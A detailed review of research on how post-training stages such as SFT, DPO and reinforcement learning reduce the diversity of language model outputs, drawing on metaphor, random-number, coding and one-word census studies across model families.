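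The six RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards need not destroy variety. On average, they kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity on every task. They also changed less in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of the school maths word problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. A proponent of latent convergence could reply that RL-Zero stayed diverse because it never fully became an assistant, and so never entered the context in which the base model's preferences show.

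The effect of reinforcement learning also varied. On GSM8K, the Instruct line regained some diversity at DPO, then lost an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning. In the Think line, reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity when averaged over all tasks. The effect depends on the state of the model entering the stage as well as on the stage itself.

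### A later stage that restored some variety

The developers of the Instruct line started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, rather than the base model, and trained it further on the broader Instruct data. The line therefore went through two rounds of SFT. Average diversity was 38% of the base model's after the first round, rose to 62% after the second, and fell to 39% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues report that in the median task, the second round regained 40% of the diversity the first had removed.

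This nearly direct test shows that later training can partly undo collapse. Changing the SFT data, with no further pretraining, restored variety to a model that had already lost most of it.

Recovery varied widely around the median from task to task, based on calculations from the paper's scores. The second round regained at least 85% of the lost diversity on algebra, on predicting the output of code, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Recovery was weakest on the kinds of tasks where people usually complain about mode collapse. The second round regained only 12% on stories, 13% on contested topics and 16% on general open-ended instructions, and diversity fell further on two other instruction tasks.

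On algebra, the extra variety came partly from correct answers. The average distance among correct answers alone was 0.119 in the base model, 0.051 after the first round of SFT and 0.110 after the second. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 76% to 56%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 78.8% to 83.2%.

Karouzos and colleagues warn that the recovery may partly come from retraining a collapsed model on any data, not only from the broader data. The study had no control run that trained Think-SFT a second time on equally narrow data. The recovered variety had also been present in the base model before it disappeared during post-training, so the result does not show that later training can add variety that a base model never had.

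### Counting questions with only one answer

Based on a different measure, Liu (2026) blames DPO in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu is concerned with detecting when a model is unsure of a fact, which can be done by sampling several answers and checking whether they disagree. This method provides no information if the model repeats one answer ten times whether it is right or wrong.

Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped answers whose text overlapped enough. The overlap score is the number of two-character sequences that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The single-cluster rate is the percentage of questions whose ten answers all fall into one group. On the first 200 questions, it was 1.0% for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruct version.

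That is a large difference between two models with the same pretraining, but the comparison covers only the start and end of post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the difference. The evidence against DPO comes from another family, in which Mistral 7B is the base model and Zephyr the finished one. The rate there rose from 0 of 200 questions (0.0%) in the base model to 3 (1.5%) after SFT and 8 (4.0%) after DPO. In Tulu 3, the rate was zero for the base model and after SFT, and the final model's rate was 0.5%, or one question.

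DPO has a larger role in another of Liu's measurements, which does not rely on these few questions. Average entropy per token, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. DPO accounted for about 70% of that fall, so it is reasonable to conclude that it narrowed the model more than SFT did in this training recipe. But Olmo's Think line shows that the evidence does not support the broader claim that DPO is the cause and SFT is not.

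The rate also depends on how Liu computes it. On all 790 questions, it was 40% for the instruct version of Qwen3-14B with text overlap and 79% with sentence embeddings. Liu reports that it rose from 28% to 55% as the overlap threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the rule as stated, the rate should not rise, because a higher threshold merges fewer answers. The threshold may be a distance rather than a similarity, or the figures may be in the wrong order.

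Answer length also complicates the results. A table in the paper gives collapse rates of 32%, 10% and 8% for limits of 40, 100 and 200 tokens on 50 questions, but the abstract gives 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions. If the table is right, much of the collapse comes from cutting answers short. The contrast between Qwen3's base and instruct versions is probably real, but the exact rates need checking before anyone relies on them.

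### Why the studies disagree about the stage

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Olmo's Think line learned from two teachers and lost its variety at SFT. The Instruct line reached DPO with more variety than the Think line and lost more at that stage. Liu's two families finished with single-cluster rates of 4.0% and 0.5%, although both used DPO. Among finished models from other developers, the rate was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. The stage that causes collapse may vary between models, because developers use different data and settings at each stage.

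The choice of measure also affects which training stage appears to cause the loss of diversity. Suppose a base model's ten answers to a question contain eight ideas. After SFT, nine answers share one idea and the tenth differs. After DPO, all ten share the same idea. SFT removed most of the variety, but the single-cluster rate doesn't change until DPO, when it shows total collapse. An average over all pairs of answers would show most of the loss at SFT.

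Results for Tulu 3 show how much the choice of measure matters. Fortier and colleagues found that DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers in the 8-billion-parameter version. Liu found that only one question in 200 collapsed completely by the end of training, and concluded that this family was barely affected. Both results can be true, because answers can become much more alike without all ten answers to a question falling into one group. Also, one study used open-ended requests and the other used factual questions.

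Even when two studies both average cosine distance, the size of a loss depends on the baseline. Karouzos and colleagues express each loss as a share of the base model's diversity, so the Instruct line's loss at DPO is 23 percentage points. Only 62% of the base model's diversity remained after SFT, so DPO removed 37% of what was left. Measured the same way, against diversity after SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in the experiment by Fortier and colleagues lost only 15% at DPO.

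Different tasks probably explain much of this gap. In the data from Karouzos and colleagues, DPO removed 66% to 71% of the Instruct line's remaining distance on two news summary tasks. It removed 5% to 32% on four sets of open-ended prompts, which covered stories, contested topics, general instructions and difficult user requests. The 15% from the other experiment falls inside that range. The two studies' results on open-ended prompts are therefore broadly consistent, with SFT leaving Olmo's answers already fairly similar and DPO causing a smaller further loss of diversity.

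Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety in the claims that answers make, using a classifier that judges whether one text implies, contradicts or has no bearing on another. On contested topics, the Think line's semantic distance fell by 78%, from 0.408 to 0.091, but its score for logical variety fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. A score above 1 means the answers contradict each other more than they agree. The answers had become similar in topic and phrasing but still made incompatible claims. This could reflect a real range of opinions or inconsistency, and the classifier can't distinguish the two.

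### Whether the lost variety was worth having

The strongest reason to doubt these measurements is that a base model's varied answers include mistakes, broken sentences and irrelevant replies, and losing those is an improvement. On one news summary task, a judge model rated the Olmo 3 base model's summaries above human-written references 27% of the time, and the finished Think model's 96% of the time. Stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

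Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate useful from harmful loss of diversity on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed the average distance between answers twice, once over all 16 answers to a prompt and once over only the correct ones, wherever at least two were correct. If post-training had only removed errors, the second figure would not change. If it falls, the correct answers have become more alike, which the researchers call "genuine narrowing".

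By their account, genuine narrowing makes up 83.4% of the lost variety on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit. The share is 57% to 64% in mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, it is less than 10%, so nearly all of the variety lost there was broken programs.

Their table of scores gives higher shares for two of these tasks than the shares they report. On MBPP, the average distance over all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the Think model, a drop of 0.202. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, which is 65% of the total. The same calculation gives 62% for the Instruct model on MBPP, and 91% to 95% for IFEval. The reason for the mismatch is unclear. With either set of numbers, the objection explains only part of the loss, but the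 higher shares would make the objection considerably weaker for MBPP.

Selection also affects the comparison, because the base model solves fewer problems and its correct answers come disproportionately from easy ones. On HumanEval, it solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Easy problems may have fewer sensible solutions, which would make the base model's correct programs look less varied than they would on the full set. Measures of program structure show the same pattern, however. Between the base and Think models, the average structural distance among correct programs fell from 0.927 to 0.590 on MBPP but only from 0.590 to 0.531 on HumanEval.

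Repeated sampling is one way to check whether the lost variety was useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and the Think model's by 0.4 points, to about 93%. The Think model was still more accurate on its first attempt than the base model was after 16. A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among correct answers, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

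On the MBPP programming exercises, post-training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 24% to 38%, but the share of exercises solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, from 54.0% for the base model to 53.2% for the Instruct model. On these exercises, the training therefore helps someone who wants one working program from a single attempt, but not someone who can run 16 programs and keep any that works.

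### Counting only usable alternatives

A user who asks for ten ideas cares how many of them are usable and different from each other. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effective semantic diversity, a form of quality-adjusted diversity. Its simplest version is the number of distinct valid answers divided by the number of attempts.

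They tested it on 108 open-ended programming prompts, which describe the input a program receives but leave open what it should do. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return identical outputs on all the tests, however different their code looks, so judging meaning doesn't require an embedding model or a human rater.

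Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than base and SFT models because they wrote many more valid programs, although their valid programs were less varied. The preference-tuned models often scored lower on measures that ignore quality.

Suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which three run, and all three do different things. A tuned model also writes ten, of which nine run, but those nine do only four different things. The base model's valid programs are more varied, but the tuned model has the higher effective diversity, 0.4 against 0.3, because its user receives four different working programs instead of three.

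Shypula and colleagues therefore confirm, for code, that tuned models repeat themselves more among valid answers, but they also show that a user may still get more usable alternatives from a tuned model. Their main comparisons use a version of their diversity measure based on pairs of programs, which avoids some problems with sample size. As printed, however, the formula counts a pair made of one working and one broken program as different. A model that writes the same working program five times and five broken ones would score 0.56, the same as a model that writes ten working programs, five of each of two kinds.

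They report the same advantage for tuned models on 100 story prompts. A judge model rates the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the two quality ratings multiplied together, then multiplied by one minus the similarity. Two stories of quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 score 0.32, while two of quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 score 0.20, so a large enough gain in quality can outweigh a large loss of variety. An author looking for one good premise may accept that trade, but a teacher whose whole class uses the same model may not.

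Filtering by quality also does little to settle the argument about metaphors for time, because nearly all river metaphors and most of the alternatives are acceptable answers. Removing bad answers would show how much of a base model's variety was nonsense, but the finished model's answers would still mostly mention a river. Of the tasks discussed here, those with checkable answers make it easiest to tell removed errors from genuine narrowing, but variety matters least for its own sake in those tasks.

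### Creating a preference or exposing one

The stage comparisons support the claim that much of the collapse can happen before preference tuning, but they do not show whether SFT creates the preference for a narrow range of outputs or exposes one already learned in pretraining.

Suppose 10% of a base model's continuations after a question about time read like an assistant's reply, and 85% of those mention a river. The other 90% read like forum posts, poems or homework sheets, and 10% of those mention a river. Overall, 17.5% of the continuations mention a river. If SFT teaches the model always to write as an assistant and changes nothing else, that share rises to 85%, and a stage-by-stage measurement would show a severe collapse at SFT.

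Alternatively, the base model might mention a river in 10% of its answers whatever the style, and SFT might teach the preference through examples that mention rivers 85% of the time. The measurement would be almost the same. Averaging over the base model's ordinary continuations mixes styles, so the similarity score can be low even if the model has a strong preference within one of them.

The two Olmo SFT checkpoints both write as assistants, but their average diversity was 38% of the base model's after the first round of SFT and 62% after the second. The choice of data therefore affects how much diversity an assistant loses, which is hard to explain if SFT only switches the model into a fixed assistant style. The checkpoints differed much less on stories and contested topics. For stories, the average distances were 0.240 and 0.276, compared with 0.540 in the base model.

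A shared preference from pretraining could explain why both checkpoints wrote such similar sets of stories. Narrow SFT data could explain it equally well, because both SFT datasets drew on answers from other post-trained models. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to examine only the base model's assistant-style answers, or change the SFT examples while keeping the base model the same.

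## Base models prompted to answer like assistants

A base model will continue almost any text, so a researcher can write the first words of an assistant's reply and see how the model finishes it without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues did this with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They collected metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, with 100 samples per topic at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and limited each sample to 30 tokens.

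Each model was given three prompts. The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic changed for other metaphors. The few-shot prompt gave three examples first, comparing life to a journey, love to a battlefield and anger to a fire. The assistant prompt put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt.

With the plain prompt, the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With the assistant prompt, a single image dominated. The most common image for each topic, and its share of the metaphors, were:

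| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time is clearly the extreme case. On the other four topics, the most common image averages 34%, which leaves room for plenty of variety. The count slightly understates the sameness, since it treats a light, a candle and a lighthouse as different images when they are nearly the same idea. Cosine similarity would have been a worse guide, because Llama's river metaphors averaged only 0.69 with each other, about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

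The size of the change from the plain prompt is less certain. Plain completions often don't name an image in the expected place. One of Llama's for nostalgia was "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother". Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that the program that extracted the images often failed on such answers. They also saw some convergence on time even with the plain prompt. They didn't try an opening in a different voice, such as "My grandmother used to say this," so it is hard to know whether the assistant's voice narrows the answers or whether any friendly lead-in would.

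### How a varied model can contain a narrow one

Llama's result supplies a measured figure for the earlier example of a base model that writes like an assistant in 10% of contexts. If "river" appears in 87% of the metaphors in those contexts and 5% of the metaphors in others, its overall share is 0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.132, or about 13%. Two metaphors drawn from all contexts will both mention a river less than 2% of the time, compared with 76% for two drawn from the assistant-like contexts. The 10% and 5% are still invented, but the gap shows why a base model's high diversity score does not refute Fortier and colleagues.

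Other research supports the idea that a base model contains something like an assistant among many other characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of tuned models that corresponds to the assistant character. Pushing the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along this direction moved their self-descriptions towards those of helpful human types. Neither work shows that this character uses a narrow range of metaphors.

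*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions continued Reddit conversations. In every pair, the base model's continuations were more varied in wording and meaning.

### What base models do better

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks where unpredictability is useful, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the tuned versions came from successive stages of Tulu 3, and the fourth was Meta's instruct model.

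When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, mostly because 7 came up too often. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, by a smaller margin, so West and Potts suggest that the bias may begin in the base model and that alignment makes it worse. The larger base model's answers were also less even than the smaller one's, which post-training cannot explain.

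The tuned models failed in a different way on sequences of ten numbers. Random sequences from this range most often contain three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences. Every tuned model's sequences most often contained none, a mistake people also make when they try to look random.

In rock paper scissors, the models played against a program that had access to their next-move probabilities and countered the most likely move. The 70B base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's instruct model won 17% and lost 67%. In a version of hide and seek, the base model escaped in 76% of rounds and the tuned models in 31% to 53%. A perfectly random player would escape in about 86%. The Tulu model after SFT alone was usually the best of the tuned models.

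West and Potts also ran four small poetry contests. Each included five poems from each of three 70B models. Human judges rated a base-model poem the most original in every contest, but never the most pleasant, and they preferred one overall in only one contest. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across the contests, preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and essentially not at all with originality (−0.08). So readers can recognise variety in the base model's poems, but preference data of this kind would give a developer little reason to preserve that variety.

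### A hundred openings for a random number

If a base model has many contexts, the number it gives most often should change with the words before it. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested this in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, using 15 tasks with a fixed list of valid answers, including a single digit, a die roll and a prime number under 50. They wrote 100 ways to begin the reply, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Huzzah! The mystical orb reveals". For each task, they collected 2,000 valid answers per opening, skipping openings that rarely produced one. They did this for the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B.

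The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. For a random digit, one opening led to a clear peak at 7 and another to a strong preference for 1. After SFT, all the openings gave nearly the same distribution, which was close to one the base model had already produced under some opening. Samanta and colleagues compare the process to a liquid crystallising and call the matching base distribution the seed.

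They measure the distance between two distributions by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the probabilities they give to each answer. The seed is the base distribution with the smallest average distance from the SFT distributions. A distance ratio then shows how tightly the SFT model gathers around it:

(largest distance from the seed to any SFT distribution) / (largest distance from the seed to any base distribution)

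The ratio would be 0 if every opening reproduced the seed exactly after SFT, and 1 if SFT distributions were as far from the seed as base distributions are. Samanta and colleagues plot the ratio and call its fall at SFT dramatic, but they don't state the ratio's value in the text.

DPO and reinforcement learning moved the distribution of answers slightly away from the seed's while concentrating it on the seed's most likely answers. To measure the concentration, the team took just enough of those top answers to hold 90% of the seed's probability, then computed how much probability each model gave to that set. By the end of post-training, this probability was about 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. The measure ignores shifts within the set, so one favourite answer could replace another there without changing the score.

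The pattern did not hold consistently when there were many possible answers. For integers from 1 to 500, the share of probability on the seed's main answers fell, although the distance ratio stayed low. These estimates are noisy because, with 2,000 samples, each integer would appear only four times on average if all were equally likely. For colour names and one-word metaphors about time, the 100 openings did not yield a usable seed. Samanta and colleagues used the average SFT distribution instead and found that later stages concentrated on it. That is evidence about DPO and reinforcement learning, but it can't show that the base model already had the SFT model's preferences.

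Even where Samanta and colleagues found a seed, the match is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the best of 100 candidate openings. Suppose each opening had a 3% chance of resembling the SFT distribution by accident. If the openings were independent, at least one would do so 95% of the time. The distance ratio doesn't correct for this, because once SFT has made all the distributions alike, a single lucky match is enough to make the ratio small. Predicting the seed before looking at the SFT model would be more convincing, and they list this as a problem for future work. A simpler check would be to measure how closely the best of the 100 matches an arbitrary target, such as a distribution that peaks at 4.

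The paper also reports that seeds transfer between model families. For instance, a search of OLMo 2's base model found the distribution closest to Tulu 3's average after SFT, and Tulu 3's later stages also concentrated on the peaks of that distribution. The search used Tulu 3's SFT answers, so it has the same selection problem, although the paper presents the OLMo 2 seed as found without any knowledge of Tulu 3's training. If the transfer is real, the most likely explanation is that both base models learned similar human habits from similar text. This would still count as inheritance from pretraining, but it would make the particular seed less important.

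### A few words that narrow the rest

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures narrowing by the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens open to the model at each step. It equals exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. An even choice among four tokens at every step gives a branching factor of 4, and complete certainty gives 1.

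Across several tasks, the branching factor of base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families was roughly 2 to 5 times that of their tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the tuned one. In story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in OLMo 2 7B (42.3% against 20.5%), but DPO reduced it more in the 13B version (25.6% against 14.9%).

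Alignment is one cause of narrowing, but the branching factor also usually falls as an answer gets longer. This happens in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model kept writing. A low value late in an answer therefore doesn't imply that post-training narrowed the model.

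Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mostly teaches a model to begin with stock words such as "Sure", and that the base model's probabilities are already narrow after those words. They tested this by "nudging" the base version of Llama 3 70B. It wrote most of each answer, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped. Because the Instruct model was the weaker of the two, the team attributes the drop to the style of the inserted words rather than to greater ability.

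The test result is consistent with latent convergence, but nudging also removes variety directly, because the tuned model inserts words where the base model is uncertain, which is where its answers would otherwise have diverged. An inserted word can carry content as well as style. If the base model was uncertain after "Time is a", the tuned model could supply "river" and determine the metaphor. Inserting only a fixed phrase at the start, as Fortier and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

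Because the branching factor also counts tokens, it treats two wordings of the same idea as different outputs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore doesn't show whether the remaining paths all lead to a river. It also doesn't show where the choices occur. Four equally likely first words, each with only one possible second word, give a branching factor of 2, and so do two equally likely choices at each of two steps.

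### Inherited or selected

These experiments are reasonable evidence that base models have narrow preferences in some assistant-like contexts. The studies are not fully independent, since West is an author of three of them and Holtzman of two. They also do not show how those preferences end up in a finished assistant.

On one reading, the assistant's narrow range of answers comes from the base model. Training a base model to answer requests puts it in a context where one answer, such as the river or the 7, already dominates, and later training stages strengthen that preference. If so, a developer cannot easily build an assistant without also narrowing its answers.

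On a more hopeful reading, post-training selects one narrow context although wider ones were available. In the river calculation, a model post-trained from the same base model to answer requests as it would in the other 90% of contexts would mention a river 5% of the time.

The results of Samanta and colleagues give the hopeful reading some support. All of their openings begin a reply to a request for a number, yet the base models' distributions varied widely from one opening to the next. The request alone did not lead the base models to favour a single number, whereas SFT made the models favour the same number after nearly every opening.

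Results from other few-shot prompts support the same conclusion. The original examples, such as love as a battlefield, are clichés, so they may have led to more clichés in the answers. Fortier and colleagues therefore tried other sets of examples for the topic of time. With well-known metaphors involving a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm, 82% of the answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional ones involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the river fell to 27% and the thief to 2%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. When one of the three examples was a cliché, the river rose again to 64%.

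The choice of examples thus explains much of the convergence under the few-shot prompt, but it cannot explain the convergence under the assistant prompt, which contains no examples. The results with the unconventional set also show that a base model can keep to the required form without settling on one image. However, the river was still the most common image, and the test did not measure the quality of the more varied metaphors.

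### When the favourite changes

Many of the base model's favourite metaphors don't survive alignment, so alignment does more than reveal what was already there. Under the assistant prompt, the base Llama model's favourites were a river for time, a time machine for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a bridge for language and a light for hope. Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on about a thousand examples, none about these topics, as a baseline for tests in which they tried to plant favourites. After this fine-tuning, the river and the shadow remained the favourites for their topics, but a photograph, a map and a compass replaced the time machine, the bridge and the light. The thief, the second main cluster of time metaphors in the prompted base model, dropped to sixth.

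The contrast is sharper for Olmo 3, whose 7B base model compared time to a thief in 85% of assistant-style answers. Fortier and colleagues printed one answer from each of its SFT, DPO and RLVR versions, and all three used a river. If those versions still used the thief 85% of the time, three independent answers would all use a river less than 0.4% of the time. The prompts were worded differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but the most common metaphor has almost certainly changed.

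Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several converging associations, and that different prompts or SFT datasets bring out different ones. When they used few-shot examples about nature, for instance, images such as mist, seeds and fog became more common. On this account, the assistant inherits a tendency to settle on some conventional image, and post-training considerably influences which one. That fits poorly with the claim that alignment merely exposes a fixed preference. This influence also does little for a user who wants variety, because Olmo 3 seems to have replaced one cliché with another.

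### Assistant text inside pretraining

A base model may also have learned to sound like an assistant from assistants' outputs in its training data. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a "midtraining" stage in which the base model is trained on 100 billion more tokens of selected text. About 1.1% of these tokens come from the dataset used for SFT of Tulu 3, and another 5.0% from Flan, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. At least 7% are synthetic reasoning traces, some generated by QwQ and Gemini models. So the model had already been trained on about 1.45 million documents of assistant training data before its first official alignment stage.

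The same problem affects the random-number study. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan data in the pool for OLMo 2's midtraining. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes synthetic data among its pretraining sources. Fortier and colleagues found that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge, and suggest that it may have seen more instruction-like text. Meta has not released the pretraining data for Llama 3.1, but any large web crawl made since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 probably contains some of its answers.

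If base models learned their narrowness from such text, the collapse would exist in the pretrained model but would not be a natural result of predicting human writing. Some of it would come from the alignment of earlier models, passed on through the data. Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that convergence may arise from the basic training objectives would then have much less support. They did not analyse the pretraining corpora directly, though they mention a preliminary finding that frequency in those corpora cannot by itself predict the favourites.

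The metaphors are evidence against simple copying. Finished assistants overwhelmingly compare time to a river, so base models that had memorised their answers should do the same, but the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief more often. They could still have learned from assistants a more general habit of giving conventional answers after a phrase like "Happy to help". Running the same prompts on a base model trained only on text from before late 2022 would test this, because such a model could not have learned the habit from ChatGPT or its successors.

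## Surveys showing that different developers' models give the same answers

If separately aligned models tend to give the same answers, the agreement probably has a common cause. If alignment narrowed each of ten developers' models to one of five equally good metaphors at random, all ten would agree about once in two million tries. Web text is an obvious candidate for the common cause, because developers pretrain on overlapping collections of it. The agreement could also come from alignment, because developers train on the outputs of each other's models and their raters may have similar tastes. Agreement between finished models therefore doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

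### Fifty answers each to a hundred prompts

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 requests that allow many good answers, such as asking for a joke about electric vehicles, from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and gave detailed results for 25 of the models. All the models had been tuned to follow instructions or chat.

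Each model answered each prompt 50 times. Among the 25 main models, the average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across the full list of models, the share was about 70%, partly because very small models' answers vary more. It was 20% for one Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters.

The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. The most striking example is a motto that two models produced word for word, but it is weaker evidence because both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

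Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt, took the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if each model's answers were similar only to one another, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The models' answers therefore overlap, but each model also has its own tendencies.

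### How much of the similarity is agreement

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the 0.8 threshold on answers from 43 of the original models. They collected pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Of these pairs, 20% still scored above 0.8 when a language model labelled the idea in each answer, and 32% did when a clustering program grouped the embeddings.

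Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas, so an effect survives this stricter test. However, the answers in each pair came from the same model, so this is evidence that models repeat themselves. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and answers with different ideas typically score near the bottom of that range.

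Labelling answers by their content gives better evidence that different developers' models agree. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of the 43 models' answers about time, and the weaver, which Jiang and colleagues had described as a second cluster, in only 3.3%. The river was also the most common image in answers from 15 newer Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, none of which was among the 43.

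Answers about time were unusually uniform, though. Across all twelve topics, which included love, food and the internet, the newer models' most common idea on each topic made up an average of 48% of the answers that could be classified, or 39% of all answers. That is a lot of agreement for 15 models, but they were far from unanimous.

### One word from 105 models

One-word answers can be compared without judging how similar two passages are. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name something in each of 95 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." A 96th prompt asked them to pick any word. The study began in July 2026 with 44 models and reached 105 in October. Most models answered each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, after allowing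 for plurals and spelling.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. The Sahara made up 99% of the answers for deserts, and oak and hammer each made up 95% in their categories. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. At the low end, honesty made up 23% of the answers for virtues. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

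The models also tend to agree when they don't give the most common answer. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. The instruction to answer in one word did not create the agreement in general, since oak still came first in 95% of the answers when Parikh removed that instruction. But the instruction did change the most common painter from van Gogh to Picasso.

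Parikh scores each model by its average surprisal, where an answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share of the other models' answers. An answer that half the others give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, at 5.30. Some of this conformity arises when the model runs. The 25 models that let the user switch off written-out reasoning averaged 2.10 bits with it off and 1.54 with their default settings.

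### People have favourites too

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh could compare them with published records of the first examples that came to people's minds. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, while people's most common answer made up 36% of theirs. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's.

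Part of that gap could come from models repeating themselves, so Parikh also counted each model once, using its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then accounted for 75% of models' answers and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The comparison is inexact because the people were American undergraduates around 2004, and researchers asked them to list as many examples as they could rather than choose one. Two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while models named it twice in 820 answers. Still, a broader group of people would probably vary more, which would widen the gap. Human habit can explain why oak is popular, but it is hard to see how habit alone could raise oak's share from 31% to 95%.

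### Base models in the census

The panel of 105 contains no base models. Parikh tested four separately, along with their later versions, by asking each version all 96 questions 20 times. The share of answers that matched the panel's favourite was:

| Model line | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
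| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 15% | not tested | not tested | 40% |

SFT moved models furthest towards the common answers in every case Parikh could test. But base models often fail to answer the question, so some of this shift comes from learning to reply.

A second test avoids this problem by reading the probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh listed about six of the panel's most common answers and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability. This was the panel's most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the two matched in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the probability of the panel's most common answer from 44% to 58% of the total for the listed answers.

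This is good evidence that the base model already favours many of the shared favourites, though 17% is easy to exceed. A person choosing from the same six trees would also pick oak more often than that. The list omits answers that only a base model would give, so the test cannot show that the base model's range of answers was narrow.

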